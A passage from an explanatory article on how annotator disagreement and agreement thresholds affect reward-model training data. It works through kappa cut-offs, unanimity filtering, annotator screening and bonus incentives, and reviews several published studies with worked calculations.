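| B is better | 26% |
| B is much better | 12% |

Training adjusts the boundaries and the scores together, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much "slightly better" is worth. But this assumes that annotators share roughly the same boundaries. If one person's "slightly better" is another's "much better", the model learns average boundaries that may fit neither person.

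Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. The main version of their method beat the best of three simpler methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons. That standard is demanding because the best simpler method varied between comparisons, but the advantage isn't consistent.

In tests of how well the method tolerates errors, moving every label by one level barely changed the average RewardBench score, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. But a one-level change can't reverse a preference, because it can only turn "slightly better" into "about equal" or "better". Replacing 25% of labels with random ones also did no visible harm. With seven possible levels, a random label has a 3 in 7 chance of favouring the other answer, so the replacements reversed only about 11% of preferences.

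### Predicting a spread as well as a score

An ordinary reward model has no way to distinguish two equally dull answers from two answers that people love or hate. If people split 50/50 on both pairs, the score gap is zero each time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore train a model to predict an average score r for each answer and a standard deviation s, which describes how much opinions of it vary:

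P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as σ does. If A leads by 1, about 84% of people prefer A when both spreads are 0.7, but only 64% do when both spreads are 2.

Comparisons alone can't determine both the scores and the spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues also ask whether each answer is above a low standard and whether it is above a high one.

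Fang and colleagues prove that, if opinions follow a normal distribution, comparing each answer with a low and a high standard is enough to determine the average and spread of opinions about it. Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low standard and 50% place it above the high one, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

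Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better final models on four datasets with divided preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, existing datasets rarely contain answers to the two extra questions, so they get those answers from another reward model or an AI judge. The model or judge gives each response one overall score, which is either above a standard or below it. The spread may therefore partly measure how hard the AI's score is to predict, rather than how much people disagree. To measure human disagreement directly, a developer would have to ask several people about the same responses.

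## What agreement thresholds do to the training data

Developers can also remove disagreement before training starts by setting an agreement threshold. They might use a dataset only if its kappa is at least 0.6, drop annotators who match the researchers on fewer than 65% of pairs, or keep only the pairs on which three annotators all chose the same answer. Each threshold raises agreement in the remaining data, but can also remove correct labels, difficult pairs or annotators with unusual tastes.

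### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale for kappa in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. He considered data reliable at 0.8, allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and later said 0.9 would be a better minimum. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews these and several other scales and concludes that the boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

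With two options in random order, the cut-offs correspond to these rates:

| Kappa or alpha | Usual meaning | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy under the fixed-answer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | "Moderate" | 70.5% | 82% |
| 0.61 | "Substantial" | 80.5% | 89% |
| 0.667 | Tentative conclusions | 83.3% | 91% |
| 0.8 | Reliable | 90% | 95% |
| 0.9 | Krippendorff's later minimum | 95% | 97% |

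Kappa was 0.44 among annotators in the summarisation project and 0.45 among InstructGPT's screened annotators. Applying Krippendorff's lower limit would have excluded both datasets, although developers trained useful reward models on them.

Content analysts need high agreement because they often report the labels themselves, such as the share of news articles that take a certain position. The usual advice is to set a higher minimum agreement when a mistaken conclusion would have serious consequences. A reward model learns patterns from thousands of labels, so random errors partly cancel out.

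Under the fixed-answer model, kappa equals (2p − 1)², which is also the earlier estimate of a label's worth, so a label from a dataset with a kappa of 0.44 is worth about 0.44 perfect labels. By this measure, 100,000 such labels are as useful as 55,000 with a kappa of 0.8. Lower agreement only means that the developer needs more labels, with no sudden change at 0.667.

When tastes differ, annotators may fall below the cut-off even if they make no mistakes. If people split 80/20 on every pair, such annotators will have a kappa of only 0.36.

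### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Suppose three annotators judge every pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. Under the fixed-answer model with 83% accuracy, the share kept is

0.83³ + 0.17³ = 0.572 + 0.005 = 58%

Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree retains 58% of pairs, and fewer than 1% of the kept labels are wrong. Each kept pair requires 3 / 0.58 = 5.2 labels, which cost about $22 at $4.17 a label and would cost $260 with specialists at $50 a label. Skipping the third label whenever the first two differ reduces the number of labels per kept pair to 4.7.

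Annotators split 2–1 on the other 42% of pairs, and the majority is right on 83% of those. The developer is discarding labels as accurate as a single annotator's, because two opposing votes cancel and leave one. By the (2p − 1)² rule, a unanimous pair is worth 0.97 perfect labels. But each pair takes three labels and only 58% of pairs are unanimous, so each label bought is worth 0.19 perfect labels, compared with 0.44 under single labelling.

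The rule does more damage when people's tastes differ:

| Vote share | Pairs kept | Kept pairs that follow the minority | True score gap | Gap in the kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 26% | 35% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 60/40 | 28% | 23% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 70/30 | 37% | 7% | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| 80/20 | 52% | 2% | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 90/10 | 73% | 0.1% | 2.20 | 6.59 |

Requiring three matching votes cubes the odds, which triples the score gap. In the flea example, 73% of people prefer summary B, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. The unanimous labels would give a gap of 3, as if 95% preferred it.

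Requiring unanimity also favours easy pairs. If annotators split 95/5 on half of a dataset's pairs and 55/45 on the other half, the 55/45 pairs make up 23% of the filtered dataset. If annotators in the summarisation project agreed as often as its researchers did, the rule would keep about 70% of the easiest pairs and 47.5% of the hardest. The hardest pairs came from an already improved model, so they most resemble the answers a reward model has to tell apart during training.

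A unanimity rule keeps every mistake that all the annotators share. In the earlier example, annotators judge a quarter of pairs by the same shortcut, which is right half the time, and are 83% accurate on the rest. Requiring unanimity raises the share of shortcut pairs to 37% and leaves 19% of the kept labels wrong, compared with 18% for a majority vote, which keeps every pair.

### What happened when researchers filtered pairs

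Stiennon and colleagues report that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them still worked better than leaving them out. Removing annotators with poorer agreement rates didn't help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests.

Weak labels can still be worth keeping, as a rough calculation shows. Ordinary training gives every label the same weight, so a weak label adds as much random variation as a good one but less information. By the same reasoning as the (2p − 1)² rule, adding weak labels helps if their value of 2p − 1 is more than half that of the other labels. If the other labels are 83% accurate, the weak ones must be more than about 67% accurate. The least proficient annotators in the summarisation project agreed with researchers on about 65% of the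 hardest pairs. If the researchers were 83% accurate, those annotators were about 73% accurate, so their labels would be worth keeping.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested filtering on the same project's data. They used pairs that more than one annotator had judged to make four training sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mixture like the original dataset's, and one random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

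The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the worst. That is unsurprising, because some of the lowest-agreement pairs had split 11 votes to 11, so either answer could have become the "chosen" one. The researchers show the accuracies only in a graph, and a test of this size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. They also say that the random set closely resembled the mixed one, because few pairs had repeated labels. The mixed set's lead over the random set may therefore be chance.

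Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. A correlation of 1 means that both produce the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
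| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement set was best for factual consistency, perhaps because annotators easily agree about obvious errors. The mixed set was better for coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge, but did badly on factual consistency. The random set had the highest average, at 0.63 compared with 0.57 for both the mixed and high-agreement sets, so these results give little reason to filter. The comparison also favored filtering because every set had 2,000 pairs, whereas in practice a threshold would leave the developer with fewer pairs.

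### A study that favours selection

Lin, Lu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), but they don't measure agreement between people. They first trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, each with one label. Then they ranked the pairs by the size of the gap between the model's two scores and trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps. This method needs no extra labels. It also ignores which answer the annotator chose, so it keeps a pair even if the model scored the rejected answer much higher.

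To check that agreement is higher when gaps are wide, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the human label less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the widest. Its repeated judgments were also more consistent on the pairs with the widest gaps.

The researchers then used the reward models to train three language models. GPT-4 compared the results with the answers that annotators had preferred in the original dataset:

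| Language model | Win rate with all pairs | With the best random subset | With the best wide-gap subset | Wide-gap pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Each win rate comes from 512 answers and has a margin of error of about 4 points. The table shows only the best of several subset sizes, which exaggerates the gains a little. Even so, the gains of about 10 points for the two larger models are unlikely to be due to chance.

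The reason the method worked is less clear. The reward models' accuracy on test pairs barely changed, but their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they gave to the annotator's choice, rose. A reward model can raise this figure just by widening the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. If it is right on 70% of pairs, the figure is 59% when every gap is 1 and 68% when every gap is 3. Wider gaps also weaken the penalty for straying from the starting model during reinforcement learning, unless the developer adjusts β. Part of the higher win rate may therefore come from stronger training instead of more accurate reward models.

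The theoretical argument is weak too. Lin and colleagues note that a single label treats a preference as certain, and argue that this distorts the loss least when nearly everyone agrees. But their derivation treats the vote share and the score gap as independent, although the Bradley-Terry formula links them. With that link, the squared error for one pair is

(1 − σ(gap))² × gap²

This is zero for evenly matched answers, largest at a gap of about 1.3, and small again for wide gaps, so it gives no reason to drop the closest pairs.

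The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Gooding and Mansoor found that the lowest-agreement pairs made poor training data, and Lin and colleagues' reward models trained on the narrowest gaps fell below 50% accuracy. Both also found problems with keeping only the easiest pairs. Lin and colleagues' results generally worsened when they kept 40% of the data instead of 60%, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

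The remaining conflict is with Stiennon and colleagues, who found that even low-confidence labels helped. Their annotators received paid training and regular feedback. In HH-RLHF, labels on the narrowest fifth of pairs agreed with GPT-4 no more often than chance, so they may have been too poor to help. The studies also judged success differently. Stiennon and colleagues measured reward model accuracy, which filtering didn't improve in Lin and colleagues' experiments either.

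### Screening and paying annotators

Screening annotators by their agreement with researchers takes a large sample of pairs that both have labeled. If the minimum is 65% agreement on 50 pairs, an annotator whose true agreement rate is 73% fails about 10% of the time, while one whose true rate is 60% passes about 24% of the time. On 200 pairs, those risks fall to less than 1% and about 9%.

A developer who dismisses an annotator can still keep the annotator's labels. Future labels cost the same whoever provides them, so it makes sense to hire someone more accurate. The old labels are already paid for, and deleting them helps only if they are poor enough to harm the reward model. In line with this, Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest annotators but found no benefit in leaving out the labels of those with poorer agreement.

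Some projects compare each annotator's labels with the majority's instead of with researchers' labels. This is cheaper, but it penalises anyone who notices something the others missed. It can also remove people for their tastes, as Dawid and Skene's method does when it treats a consistent minority as inaccurate.

Paying for agreement makes this worse because annotators can earn more by guessing what others will choose than by judging the answers themselves. Suppose a developer pays a $1 bonus for matching another annotator. An annotator spots a false claim in a fluent answer but expects 70% of the others to miss it and choose that answer. Choosing honestly would earn the annotator 30 cents on average, while choosing the wrong answer would earn 70 cents. If everyone picks the longer answer, everyone gets the bonus on every pair. A careful annotator would match them only half the time if length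 were unrelated to quality.

Klie and colleagues warn generally that annotators can game bonus targets. Questions with known answers are a safer basis for payment if annotators can't recognise them. Bonuses for matching researchers' answers still reward guessing, but annotators have to guess what the researchers want, which may be what the developer is paying for. Hourly pay reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if annotators can lose their jobs for low agreement.

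### Safety labels without the inconsistent annotators

To study safety labels, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators who had rated requests for PluriHarms into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points.

Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 out of 100 as the boundary between harmless and harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 requests, and the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the percentage combines both counts, removing the less consistent half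 changed only about 11% of verdicts.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are the same size, removing one would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. But the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so filtering out the less consistent ones would still make a safety dataset stricter.

But the measure of inconsistency may not identify bad annotators. It divides the variation in a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. An annotator who gives a low score to a question about recognising risks and a high score to a request for dangerous instructions can therefore look less consistent than one who rates every request about self-harm as equally harmful. Removing the first annotator would discard the more careful ratings. Ghafouri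 and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Whether thresholds erase minority views

An agreement threshold can remove a whole group of annotators who are no less accurate than the rest. Suppose half of the pairs depend on facts, and every annotator judges 90% of those correctly. The other half depend on style, and 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer while 30% always prefer the longer one. Annotators who prefer short answers will agree with a random colleague on 76% of all pairs, and those who prefer long answers on 56%. A 65% threshold would remove everyone who prefers long answers.

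Agreement among the remaining annotators rises from 70% to 91%, and kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.82, which moves the dataset from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. These annotators are no better at checking facts, but their preference for short answers is now unanimous, up from a 70/30 split.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing one winner can also hide other answers that most people accept. They had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers and could accept any number of them. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

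One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, formed in 1963. Annotators who choose different dates may both have good reasons, but under a unanimity rule their disagreement would remove the pair from the training data.

The 79% doesn't show that participants shared reasons for accepting the same answers. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, each answer would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. Their written explanations are better evidence, since some defended a second answer on cultural or practical grounds. The study tested the choice of a single winner. It did not train a reward model or apply an agreement threshold.

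Developers can reply that a single model must still act on one rule, because it has to either answer or refuse a borderline request even when people are evenly divided. Chua and colleagues accept that a single score is useful for training. A reward model can give two acceptable answers equally high scores, as long as its training labels record that people were divided.

A developer may have good reason to choose a rule, but that doesn't justify deleting the votes first. If the votes are kept, the developer can see that 30% of people want longer answers and decide whether to give everyone short ones, ask users what they prefer, or adapt to the request. Applying an agreement threshold makes that choice in advance, and the filtered data no longer show the alternative.

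### Choosing a threshold

Test data can justify a stricter threshold than training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained on all their labels but used only high-confidence ones to choose between reward models. For each annotator, they set the confidence cut-off so that the labels above it should match the researchers' labels 80% of the time. If the researchers were 83% accurate, those high-confidence labels were about 95% accurate. This accuracy makes it easier to tell a good reward model from a slightly worse one. But confident labels tend to come from easier pairs, so developers need a separate test on close pairs.

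The right way to handle disagreement in training data depends on why people disagree. Extra votes can correct careless errors, but not a shortcut that everyone uses. If a prompt or instruction is unclear, Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting disputed items by hand and rewriting the guidelines before discarding anything. If tastes differ, the developer should keep the individual votes, unless the product has a fixed policy that makes some of them wrong.

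Whether to discard a disputed pair also depends on the cost of replacing it. When two annotators disagree, a third label costs $4.17 and, under the fixed-answer model, gives an answer with 83% accuracy. A single label on a new pair gives the same accuracy but adds the cost of creating the pair. The third label is better value if the disagreement came from a random mistake. If the pair is so close that everyone guesses, a third label adds nothing to the ranking, and a new pair is better value. Liu and colleagues could discard millions of pairs when they built Skywork-Reward-V2 because they had collected them from public datasets, whereas a cardiologist's case may take an hour to replace.

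Replacing an annotator has a fixed cost. If training the replacement costs $500 and raises accuracy from 73% to 83%, each label is worth 0.44 perfect labels instead of 0.21. The same $500 would buy 120 labels at the higher accuracy, so the replacement recovers its cost after about 230 labels.
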